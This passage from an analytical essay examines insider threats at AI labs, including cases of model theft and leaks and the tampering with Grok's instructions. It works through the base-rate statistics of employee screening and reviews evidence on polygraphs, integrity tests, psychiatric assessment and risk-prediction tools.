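One argument for the researchers is that the recipient, a safety organization, does not compete with OpenAI for customers and may be better placed than the company to judge a danger that the company would prefer to play down. Outsiders also need some access to a lab's evidence to check its claims about safety. These arguments do not establish why the three researchers acted, or that they shared everything OpenAI says they did. But a dismissal shows only that an employer found its own rules were broken, not that anyone stole anything or did any harm.

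The same act can be a leak, a breach of confidence and a public-interest disclosure. A leak passes restricted information to someone without permission to have it. A breach of confidence breaks a duty of secrecy, even if it causes no harm. A public-interest disclosure reveals a danger or wrongdoing that others have good reason to know about, and whistleblower law protects some of these disclosures. Suppose a researcher emails a safety group an unpublished test result showing that a model helps users make weapons. The email is a leak, and it breaks the researcher's contract. It may also be in the public interest, particularly if managers ignored the result. If the email also describes a valuable training method, that part exposes a trade secret.

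Security software would record the same event in each version, a restricted file sent to an outside address. To tell the versions apart, someone would need to know what the file contained, whether the sender had raised the matter internally and how managers had responded. The company holds most of that information, and it may be the subject of the complaint.

A company that treats every disclosure as a betrayal can lose warnings about its own weaknesses, as OpenAI's security record shows. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about lax controls with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Reuters' sources may have broken confidentiality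 agreements, but they disclosed that the company was vulnerable to theft. A screening program that looked for disaffection or sympathy with outside critics could easily have flagged the employees who were trying to improve security.

### Kinds of insider and means of discovery

The table omits the dismissed researchers because the public facts are not enough to classify what they did. The two changes to Grok share a row but count as separate incidents, for a total of seven.

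| Case | Kind of insider | Means of discovery | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Thief for gain | Upload alert, then news of his pitch to investors | Seven theft convictions; a year in prison less one day |
| Three engineers, Google and another company | Not established; alleged transfer to Iran | Google's security systems, for the first alleged copying | Criminal charges, February 2026 |
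| Intern, ByteDance | Aggrieved employee, according to the company | Internal investigation | Dismissal and civil suit, 2024 |
| Grok's instructions, xAI (two incidents) | Not established; one employee reportedly meant to help | Users noticed Grok's instructions or answers | No public case against an individual |
| Former engineer, xAI | Thief for gain, as alleged | Routine review of logs | Civil suit; temporary court order, September 2025 |
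| Alfozan, OpenAI | Not established; prosecutors allege Saudi contacts | Staff found the device; cameras pointed to a suspect | Criminal charge; prosecutors sought to revoke his bond |

Monitoring software contributed to three of the seven discoveries, and at least three came about because people noticed something odd. None is known to have begun with a psychological assessment, a medical report or a colleague's concern about someone's health.

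### How these insiders compare with the pilots

If the allegations are true, five of the seven incidents involved planning. The exceptions are the two changes to Grok. Gain was the apparent motive in two cases, Ding's and the former xAI engineer's, and may also have been Alfozan's motive if prosecutors are right about the job offers. Grievance appears only in the ByteDance case, and visible distress appears in none of the seven.

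Like these people, the pilots showed signs of planning. The Germanwings co-pilot may have rehearsed, and the LAM captain acted only once he was alone. The two groups differ more in what they expected to happen next. A pilot who crashes on purpose expects to die, so neither punishment nor certain discovery is likely to stop him. Ding expected to run a company, and people who plan to enjoy the proceeds have reason to fear being caught. They also generally need weeks or months to collect what they want, and they leave traces as they go. This gives their employer more time to intervene than the captain of the Germanwings flight, who had ten minutes.

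A peer support program would have had little to offer Ding. No one has shown that he was in difficulty, and a confidential conversation would not have outweighed his founder's stake in a start-up. An assessment at hiring probably wouldn't have helped either, since he began copying files about three years after he joined. If ByteDance is right about its intern's motive, a fair way to settle arguments over computing time might have helped more than either measure. Support could still help employees whose debt or loneliness makes them easy to recruit, but none of the seven incidents clearly involves such an employee.

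This is weak evidence that distress is unimportant at AI labs. If 35 percent of all insider incidents involved a person in visible distress, a random sample of seven would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.65^7 ≈ 0.049). So even if these seven incidents were a fair sample, which is a generous assumption, they could not rule out a share of about a third.

Court records and company statements are a biased sample of insider incidents, because an incident appears in them only if someone discovers it and someone makes it public. Careless insiders are more likely to be caught, such as a person who leaves a bag containing a recorder and a wallet in the office. Incidents are more likely to become public if prosecutors want to bring a case or one company wants to sue another. An employer who discovers that a sick employee has damaged a training run may well arrange treatment and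 a quiet departure, partly to protect the employee's privacy.

Aviation has a more complete record of its worst events, because an airline cannot hide a crash and investigators usually look into the crew's health. Yet only some of the pilots had a known psychiatric disorder. Nobody has made comparable inquiries into the people involved in the cases at AI companies. The published cases give a lab good reason to monitor what leaves its network and to require a second person's approval for changes to its models. They don't show how many of its staff have the kind of trouble that the airline measures address.

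## The arithmetic of looking for rare offenders

Suppose a lab tried to identify dangerous employees in advance, using a questionnaire, an interview or software that scores behavior. The results would depend on the test's accuracy, but even more on how rare dangerous employees were. The lab could calculate most of this without knowing what the test measured.

The calculation uses three numbers. The base rate is the share of the group who would do the harmful act. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless people whom it clears. With a specificity of 90 percent, one harmless person in ten is a false positive. A manager looking at a flagged name needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are dangerous.

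### Positive predictive value

To find it, divide the dangerous people whom the test flags by everyone whom it flags. Written as shares of the whole group, this is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 staff, 200 of them in sensitive posts with access to model weights, training or safeguards. Nobody knows how many would steal or sabotage, but this example assumes 5 of the 5,000. A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would flag 4 of those 5, along with a tenth of the 4,995 harmless staff, or about 500 people. Only 4 of the about 504 people flagged, or 0.8 percent, would be dangerous.

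A flag from the test raises the chance that an employee is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 126. But a manager who hears that the test is "90 percent accurate" could easily think a flagged employee has a 90 percent chance of being dangerous. A clean result adds little, because the employee was almost certainly harmless to begin with. It lowers the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500.

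The table keeps the 5,000 staff and the 80 percent sensitivity, and varies the other two numbers.

| Dangerous staff | Specificity | Dangerous staff flagged | Harmless staff flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 90% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 4 | 50 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| 50 | 90% | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 90% | 400 | 450 | 47% |

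Better sensitivity hardly helps. If a test caught all five dangerous people at 90 percent specificity, about 99 percent of the people it flagged would still be harmless. Specificity would have to be about 99.92 percent for half of those flagged to be dangerous. *Detecting Infrequent Deception* makes the same point about lie detection in general, arguing that catching rare liars requires far more accuracy than even the keenest supporters of these methods claim. The numbers are worse for pilots. If one in 33,000 would crash on purpose during a career, as the rough estimate from past crashes suggests, the example test would flag about 4,100 harmless pilots for each dangerous one.

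A lab can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before it flags anyone, but it then misses more offenders. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people once they show a certain number of warning signs. As this threshold rises, false positives soon fall very fast. True positives hold steady until the threshold exceeds the number of signs a real offender typically shows, and then they fall quickly too. Careful insiders leave few signs, so they would be among the first the system misses.

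A good overall score can hide a high false-positive rate. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models on spotting insiders in synthetic company records. Two of them, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, both scored 0.80 out of 1 overall for their verdicts, but DeepSeek wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of normal cases and Llama 81.3 percent. In the example lab, those rates would wrongly flag about 105 and 4,060 harmless people, respectively. A lab buying such a tool should ask for its false-positive rate first.

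### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed whether the US Department of Energy should use polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning roughly that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee nine times out of ten. Guessing would score 0.5.

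An examiner can set such a test to be suspicious or lenient. At the suspicious setting, 8 of the 10 spies fail and so do 1,598 innocent employees, so 99.5 percent of those who fail are innocent. At the lenient setting, only 39 innocent employees fail, but 8 spies pass. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring everyone innocent would be correct 99.9 percent of the time. Compared with the lenient setting, the suspicious one catches 6 more spies and implicates 1,559 more innocent people, or about 260 for each extra spy.

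Even these figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy all tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so the examiner knew what to ask about. Screening questions have to be vague, and a spy has the motive and resources to learn how to beat the test. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

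The same test can be useful in a criminal investigation. The National Research Council considered a weaker test, with an index of 0.80, set to catch half of all liars. If half of the suspects tested are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are lying. If 1 in 1,000 employees tested is a serious threat, 0.4 percent of those who fail are lying. Improving the test cannot make up that difference. In an appendix to the review, the National Academies calculate that raising the index from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number of false positives per offender caught to about an eighth, if the test still catches half of offenders. Lowering the base rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies that number by about 1,000.

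Agencies that dislike false alarms can end up with a test that almost everyone passes. The US Department of Defense reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, in which 290 people (3 percent) gave significant responses or substantive information. The National Research Council inferred from rates this low that the test was set so leniently that most serious threats would pass. It also found that many polygraph and counterintelligence officials believed passing cleared a person of suspicion. It judged that the FBI spy Robert Hanssen would probably have passed three such tests during 15 years of spying, even without trying to cheat.

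Attempts to predict violence face the same problem as lie detectors. After the 2009 mass shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, the Pentagon asked its scientific advisers whether it could predict such attacks. The Defense Science Board's *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2012) reused the same figures for a base of 10,000 people, 10 of them capable of extreme violence, and stressed that no existing test came close to that accuracy. It recommended giving up on prediction and setting up teams, led by law enforcement, to assess reported threats and intervene early.

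Real data from the US Army show the same pattern. A different paper with the same title, *Predicting Violent Behavior*, examines 48,752 soldiers rated as high risk. This group included 2,020 of the 5,771 soldiers who committed violent crimes, or 35 percent, but about 96 percent of the group committed no such crime. In a later sample of 43,248 service members, only 16 committed a violent crime, and 8 of those were in the riskiest 5 percent. That riskiest group had ten times its share of offenders, which is a good result by the usual standards of prediction, but only 1 in 270 of its roughly 2,160 members committed a violent crime.

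### Testing fewer people

One response is to test only the people who could do the most damage. The Department of Energy eventually did this, cutting the number of employees subject to polygraphs from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In the example lab, testing only the 200 people in sensitive posts would produce about 20 false positives instead of 500. But each flag would be no more likely to be right unless dangerous people were more common in those posts. If one of the five were among the 200, about 4 percent of flags would be right.

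A lab can make each flag more reliable by testing only people it already has some reason to worry about. Suppose colleagues have raised concerns about 100 of the 5,000 staff, and 2 of those 100 are dangerous. The base rate in this group is 2 percent, 20 times the rate in the whole lab. The same test now flags, on average, 1.6 dangerous people (80 percent of 2) and 9.8 harmless ones (10 percent of 98). About 14 percent of flagged people are dangerous, and the lab has about 11 cases to look into instead of 504.

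But testing only the staff whom colleagues report finds fewer offenders. Colleagues noticed only 2 of the 5, and the test misses a fifth of those, so the two stages together catch 32 percent of dangerous staff (0.4 × 0.8), compared with 80 percent for testing everyone. The three whom nobody reported never take the test, and a planted agent who behaves well around colleagues would probably be one of them.

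Multiplying the rates this way assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, and the National Research Council warns that combining them helps less when the mistakes are correlated. Colleagues may report people who are blunt, anxious or solitary, and a personality test may flag people for the same traits. If 30 percent of the harmless people colleagues reported also failed the test, instead of 10 percent, only about 5 percent of flags would be correct. The council found no serious research on how well such combinations work in security screening.

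False alarms become more common if the lab flags anyone who fails either of two tests. Two independent tests of this quality, given to everyone, would catch 96 percent of dangerous staff but also flag about 950 harmless people, almost a fifth of the workforce. Repeating a test has a similar effect. If its errors are independent from year to year, a yearly test with 90 percent specificity would flag 41 percent of harmless staff at least once in five years.

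Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) made a similar recommendation for the US Department of Defense in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. Traits linked to insider attacks, such as narcissism and introversion, are common, so using them for prediction would produce many false positives. They advised the department to start with the highest-risk jobs rather than screen every applicant, and to assess existing employees when a colleague or supervisor reports a concern.

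### What happens after a flag

The one-stage test's errors do far less harm if the lab responds to a flag with a conversation instead of a dismissal. If the lab dismisses everyone flagged, it loses a tenth of its staff to remove four dangerous people. An hour's conversation with each flagged employee would take about 504 hours in total, roughly a quarter of one employee's working year.

A conversation also changes what counts as an error, because some of the 500 harmless people flagged may be exhausted, ill or in debt. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 staff are in serious difficulty, and the lab uses a test to look for them. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 47 percent of the people flagged would need help, as in the last row of the table. Psychological tests are therefore much better suited to offering support than to finding saboteurs, but only if the conversation is really about support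 and not a disguised security interview.

But a conversation stops fewer insiders than dismissal does. A thief can deny everything, as Google's engineers did in their signed statements. The National Research Council advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors handle imperfect screening tests in much the same way, but they usually have a more accurate test to use next. Security officers don't, so an innocent employee who fails a screening test may stay under suspicion for a long time. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years.

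### When screening is worth its cost

Screening is worthwhile only if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of testing plus the cost of the false positives:

Dangerous people flagged × chance that the response stops them × harm each would do > cost of testing + harmless people flagged × cost of each false positive

If we ignore the cost of testing and assume that the response always works, testing everyone in the example lab is worthwhile if one insider does more than about 125 times as much harm as one false positive (500 ÷ 4). With two-stage testing, that threshold falls to about 6 times (9.8 ÷ 1.6). If the response stops only a quarter of the insiders it is aimed at, both thresholds quadruple.

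Courts face a similar choice, and the English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, Bushway (2013) applied this thinking to hiring and estimated how much worse a missed offender would have to be than a false positive to justify using prison records. The National Research Council set out the terms of such a calculation for polygraphs but advised against basing policy on it, because the estimates were too weak and reasonable people would disagree about how to weigh morale at a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

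False positives generally do less harm in hiring than among existing staff. Martin and Terris argue in *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"* that a high false-positive rate is usually a poor argument against a valid hiring test. This is partly right, because an employer with 20 applicants for one job must reject 19 of them anyway. Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel (1993) object in *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* that none of the psychologists being criticized held the crude view that a test is useless whenever most people who fail it are suitable. For an AI lab, the harm from rejecting a suitable applicant depends largely on how easily it can find someone else. The National Research Council contrasts rejecting a nuclear physicist with rejecting a baggage screener, and a specialist in training large models is closer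 to the physicist.

A defender of screening can reply that the theft of a frontier model might be so damaging that almost any number of false positives is acceptable. Baweja and colleagues made a version of this argument to the Department of Defense, saying that screening is expensive but an attack by someone the department never screened would cost more. The inequality allows for this. If one theft did 100,000 times as much harm as one false positive, testing all 5,000 staff would easily satisfy it.

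The same reasoning would justify dismissing staff at random. Dismissing 500 of them this way would remove half an insider on average, and at that ratio the harm prevented would be 100 times the harm done by the false positives. A very large harm can justify almost any measure that has some chance of preventing it, so the size of the harm is not enough reason to choose screening. A lab has to compare screening with other uses of the same money and goodwill, such as requiring a second person to approve any transfer of model weights.

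The reply therefore depends on the size of the harm, how many staff members intend to steal, and how sensitive the test is to the most capable of them. That sensitivity may be well below the test's average, since a trained agent will prepare for the test. The reply also depends on how often the lab's response would stop a thief and how much of the harm the lab's other defenses would prevent anyway. If managers relax those defenses because everyone has passed a test, screening could leave the lab less safe.

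False positives may also create new insiders. Testing everyone in the example lab puts about 500 harmless people under suspicion and catches 4 dangerous ones. If being suspected turned 1 in 125 of those harmless people against their employer, the program would create as many insiders as it caught.

The arithmetic leaves out deterrence, which could favor screening. If a test persuaded two of the five would-be insiders to give up or never apply, the lab would avoid two offenders without identifying them. Deterrence only requires people to believe that the test works. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more admissions than a fake one that the person believes is real. The council thought some deterrent effect was likely, but was struck by how little research there was on it. Fear of the test may also deter honest applicants who know how often it is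 wrong.

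## Studies of how well tests predict harmful conduct

The example lab's test, with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, was hypothetical, but researchers have measured how well real tests predict workplace theft, absenteeism, suicide and violence. There are too few known spies and saboteurs for the same kind of study, so a lab has to judge how well the results for these more common problems would apply to spying and sabotage.

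### Integrity and personality tests

Employers, especially retailers, use integrity tests to identify applicants likely to steal or break rules. Overt tests include questions about attitudes to dishonesty, and some include questions about what the applicant has stolen. Personality-based tests have a disguised purpose. They measure traits such as reliability and trustworthiness, and are designed to predict a wider range of problems, including absence, drug use and violence at work.

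To validate a test, researchers calculate the correlation between people's scores and their conduct, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992; published in a journal in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*) collected 665 correlations, 443 of them with misconduct at work, and estimated an average of 0.47 for misconduct. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies under stricter rules and got 0.32.

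Both averages depend heavily on how researchers learned about the misconduct. Ones and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.32 with outside measures, such as company records and supervisors' ratings. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found 0.42 for self-reports and 0.15 for employee records. Records miss the thieves nobody catches, which lowers the correlation. Self-reports raise it, because someone who admits to stealing on the test will probably admit to it again on the questionnaire used to check the test. In one group of studies, current employees took an overt test and reported their misconduct at about the same time, which is more like asking the same question twice than predicting behavior. The estimated correlation in those studies was 0.99.

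The two teams also accepted different studies. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of all 43 tests they knew were in use in the United States and accepted unpublished reports, even raw computer printouts. Van Iddekinge and colleagues required studies to meet professional standards for test validation. In a reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), they reported that only about 30 percent of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria.

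Companies that sell tests have an interest in good results. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in other studies, though for job performance rather than misconduct. Ones and colleagues had checked for a related bias and found almost no difference between published and unpublished results. Their check does not rule out bias in test publishers' studies, because those studies can also appear in journals.

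The original team, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, disputed the lower estimate in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012). They objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris, Jones and colleagues correctly noted that even the lower figures confirmed a meaningful link between test scores and misconduct.

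More recent work gives reason for caution about the high estimates. According to the recruitment firm Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a 2021 review by Sackett and colleagues found that many earlier meta-analyses had substantially overestimated how well selection methods predict job performance. Hudson Solutions' *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection* attributes the error to common statistical corrections. The review covered job performance, so it doesn't provide a new estimate for theft.

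The most relevant estimate for a lab is a correlation of 0.13, from the more favorable of the two meta-analyses. Ones and colleagues estimated it from studies in which applicants took an overt test and researchers later compared their scores with theft that employers had detected. They suspected that the estimate was too low because employers detect theft unreliably, but calculated that a generous allowance for this would raise it only to 0.20. For a broad mix of misconduct, measured the same way, the correlation was 0.39.

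To see what such correlations mean in practice, suppose 1,000 employees take a test and the employer flags the 100 with the worst scores. The table shows how many of the 100 worst-behaved employees would be flagged, assuming that scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | What it describes | Worst 100 employees flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names picked at random | 10 |
| 0.13 | Theft that employers detected, 1992 estimate | 14 |
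| 0.15 | Misconduct in employee records, 2012 estimate | 15 |
| 0.32 | All misconduct, 2012 estimate | 23 |
| 0.47 | All misconduct, 1992 estimate | 31 |

At a correlation of 0.15, the test finds five more of the worst hundred than random selection would, and 85 of the 100 people it flags are not among them. These numbers slightly overstate the tests' accuracy, because both teams adjusted the correlations upward to allow for errors in measuring misconduct. Before that adjustment, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 for all misconduct, at which a test would find about 20 of the worst hundred.

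A test that does slightly better than chance can save money for a supermarket that hires thousands of people a year and loses a little to each dishonest one, but it is much less useful to a lab that worries about one catastrophic theft. Ones and colleagues also found that integrity scores predict supervisors' ratings of job performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41, so an employer may have other reasons to use them.

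The misconduct in these studies also has little in common with stealing a model. About three quarters of the correlations collected by Ones and colleagues came from service industries, especially retail. They concluded that the tests measure general conscientiousness, not a specific tendency to steal. The tests should therefore help identify people who skip shifts or steal cash, but they may be little use against an insider like Linwei Ding, who spent months quietly copying Google's documents. Such theft takes patience and attention to detail, which are part of conscientiousness.

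Integrity test scores, however, correlated more strongly with misconduct in highly complex jobs (0.68) than in jobs of medium complexity (0.40). If this pattern held at AI labs, the tests would be more useful there than in shops. But the result rests on 21 correlations covering 2,246 people, and Ones and colleagues did not separate self-reports from company records when they compared jobs. They had expected the opposite pattern and called their explanation speculative.

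### Psychiatric questionnaires and interviews

The problem in the Germanwings case was illness, which integrity tests are not meant to find. In May 2022 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, launched MESAFE, a two-year research project on diagnosing and treating mental disorders that could make pilots or air traffic controllers unsafe. An early MESAFE review, *Report on the review of diagnostic measures* (Tomasello, Brambati and colleagues, 2022), starts from the problem that aviation medicine had no specific, standard, validated method for assessing mental health.

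A questionnaire can work well in a clinic and still lack this kind of validation. Clinic patients generally want help and have reason to describe their symptoms accurately, while a pilot who does so may lose a license. Unlike a clinic doctor, an aviation doctor must also decide whether a pilot can fly safely, and knowing that the pilot is depressed is not enough to decide that.

MESAFE responded by designing a procedure to assess the risk that a mental disorder will incapacitate someone. EASA's *Report on the analysis of the availability of diagnostic tests* sets out the procedure, with diagnostic tools and guidelines for using them. In slides from June 2025, after the project had ended, its deputy technical coordinator still listed the lack of validated methods as a current problem (Brambati (2025), in *The Mental Incapacitation Risk Assessment Process (MIRAP)*), though he may only have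 been restating the project's starting point. Incapacitation is also a different outcome from sabotage, since a pilot who intends to crash has to be capable enough to do it.

An EASA survey of doctors who examine pilots found that they assess mental health in different ways. At a pilot's first application, the most common methods were structured interviews (59 doctors) and questionnaires given during the examination (58), while 33 doctors used sets of clinical tests and 10 said they did not assess mental health. When pilots renewed their certificates, doctors relied most on unvalidated questionnaires (64 doctors). A good test would matter most at renewal, since an illness like the Germanwings co-pilot's may begin only after the first certificate.

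A clinical interview at an AI lab could reveal that an employee needs treatment, which is worth knowing for the employee's sake, but it is much less likely to reveal that a healthy employee plans to sell the company's research.

### Prediction of suicide and violence

Like insider attacks, suicide and violence are rare, but hospitals and armies record enough cases to test predictions properly. Several teams have used machine learning to search medical records for combinations of factors that precede these events.

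*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged 45 percent of those who later died by suicide and rated 95 percent of the others as low risk. Of the patients flagged for suicide risk, 6 percent died by suicide. The equivalent figure was 17 percent for self-harm that led to hospital treatment, which is more common.

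These figures come largely from people already receiving medical care. Spittal and colleagues put the suicide rate in the general population at 0.01 percent a year and calculated that the positive predictive value there would fall to about 0.1 percent. At that suicide rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would average one suicide every two years. An algorithm with 95 percent specificity would flag about 250 of the staff and would more likely than not miss the person who died.

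The review also shows how a study's design can inflate a test's measured accuracy. Some studies compare known cases with people selected because they are not cases, often in equal numbers, instead of following everyone in a population. For self-harm, average sensitivity was 82 percent in these studies and 46 percent in studies that followed whole groups. Testing insider-detection software on equal numbers of convicted thieves and ordinary employees could similarly inflate its measured accuracy.

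Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older paper questionnaires and not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommended assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm.

Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new groups of patients, though researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 on outside data. They also note the argument that without a model, doctors must still decide who gets scarce treatment, using only personal judgment. This is a reasonable case for using a model in a clinic, where a false positive usually means extra care.

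A US Army study shows why people can disagree about the same evidence. *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)* describes 68 soldiers who died by suicide within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital. Using machine learning, researchers identified the riskiest 5 percent of hospital stays, and 53 percent of the suicides followed those stays. That is useful to a hospital planning follow-up care, but the suicide rate even in this group was about 3.8 percent a year, so the prediction was wrong for the great majority of those flagged.

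Predictions of violence appear more accurate because researchers usually test them on people with a violent past. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. Four widely used tools scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, on which guessing scores 0.5. In the few studies that reported it, the positive predictive value, meaning the share of patients flagged as high-risk who went on to reoffend violently, ranged from 30 to 74 percent. All but one of the studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because of weak statistical analysis.

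A lab could not expect predictive values like these, because its staff are far less likely to be violent than former patients of secure hospitals. For violent reoffending, Ogonah and colleagues found sensitivities of up to 80 percent and specificities of up to 85 percent. Even a tool that combined those two highest figures would produce more false positives than the example lab's imaginary test.

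Neither suicide nor violent reoffending closely matches the harms a lab fears. Almost everyone who dies by suicide kills nobody else, so even a perfect suicide test would flag many people who posed no threat to passengers or colleagues. Tools that predict violent reoffending can often use a record of earlier violence, but an engineer who steals model weights may have no record of any kind.

### Traits of known insiders

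Lists of warning signs for insiders often include personality traits such as narcissism. Most of the research behind these lists describes people whom an employer or the police had already caught. Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell (2026), in *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally*, point out that such studies identify features offenders share but generally do not measure how much those features contribute to the harm. The studies also leave out harmless colleagues with the same traits.

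Sex is a simple example of the problem. Lilja-Lolax and colleagues cite two studies of the financial sector. In one, 69 percent of insider fraudsters were women, and in the other, 58 percent of those behind insider cyber incidents were men. These numbers may reflect only who held the jobs that made each offense possible.

Researchers can get around the shortage of cases by asking ordinary people what they would do. Forsyth, Ewens and Anglim (2026), in *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, gave 470 volunteers personality questionnaires and three short stories about espionage, computer sabotage and fraud. The volunteers rated how likely they would be to commit each act, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely would), and the average rating was 1.7.

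Sadism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) each had a correlation of about 0.5 with willingness to commit the acts. Narcissism had a correlation of only 0.29, or 0.14 for espionage alone, and it added nothing to the prediction once the analysis included the other three traits. Popular accounts link narcissism with spies more often than any other trait, so a lab that relied on those accounts would screen for the weakest predictor of the four.

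The correlations of 0.5 are much higher than those between integrity tests and company records, but they are probably weak evidence about real insiders. The volunteers described both their character and their intentions in one sitting, with no job at stake, so the study has the same weakness as self-reports in integrity research. Rating a story is also very different from committing a crime.

Forsyth and colleagues also varied the circumstances in the stories. Average willingness to commit sabotage rose from 1.26 to 1.61 when people imagined that they were about to lose their job, and to 1.54 when they imagined feeling betrayed by their employer. Willingness to commit espionage did not rise in either case. A lab can control how it dismisses people, but not their personalities.

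Unlike most insider research, the study by Lilja-Lolax and colleagues used comparison groups. They studied people who volunteered for Swedish military training between 2010 and 2017, and found 650 who later underwent a security investigation serious enough to require a decision about their access. They compared these people with two groups of 650 drawn from other volunteers who held security-classified posts. One group was a random sample, and the other had the same mix of recruits, soldiers, officers and civilians as the investigated group.

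All of them had taken a test of mental ability before joining. Psychologists had also interviewed them and rated their general psychological functioning, including emotional stability, social skills and tolerance of stress. On a scale from 1 to 3, those later investigated averaged 2.21 and the comparison groups 2.26 and 2.27, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone shown one person from each set who guessed that the lower-rated one was later investigated would be right about 53 percent of the time.

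Psychologists' ratings of suitability for command were somewhat better predictors. Each extra point was associated with 25 to 34 percent lower odds of an investigation, but most of these associations were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex and mental ability. Sex was a much stronger predictor than either rating. Women had 61 to 75 percent lower odds than men, but employers generally cannot lawfully screen by sex.

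Few of these cases resembled espionage. In 72 percent of them the concern was purely criminal, most often drugs or violence, and in another 15 percent it was crime combined with something else. That should have made prediction easier, since drug use and violence are more common than spying and have better-known links to personality. But in 361 of the 650 cases the problem first arose after the assessment, on average more than four years later, which made prediction harder.

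### Narrow ranges and faked answers

Defenders of psychological assessment can reasonably reply to the Swedish result that the armed forces had already turned some people away. Those who remained may have been too alike for a test to separate them, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Lufthansa's pilot selection, which turned away the great majority of applicants, is a more extreme case. If selection removed nearly everyone with poor emotional stability, emotional stability would predict little among the pilots, even if it mattered a great deal among the applicants.

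The size of the effect depends on how much selection narrows the spread of scores. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is

*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If the correlation is 0.32 among applicants and hiring halves the spread of test scores, the correlation among staff would be about 0.17. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, the test would then find 16 of the worst hundred instead of 23.

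This reply supports testing applicants more than testing current staff. A weak correlation among people who passed may mean that the first assessment worked, but a second test of the same people can detect only the differences that remain. It is also unclear how much the reply applies to AI labs. Labs select hard for technical ability, and Ones and colleagues cite several studies in which integrity scores had almost no correlation with mental ability. A lab that hires only brilliant people may therefore hire a group whose honesty varies nearly as much as its applicants' did. In the studies Ones and colleagues collected, the spread of integrity scores averaged 81 percent of the spread among applicants, a mild restriction.

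Faking is a more serious problem for a lab. Someone who wants a job can usually guess the answer the employer wants to a question about stealing. Among job applicants, scores on overt tests had a correlation of 0.46 with admissions of misconduct, compared with 0.99 among people who already had the job. Ones and colleagues think applicants were less willing to admit what they had done.

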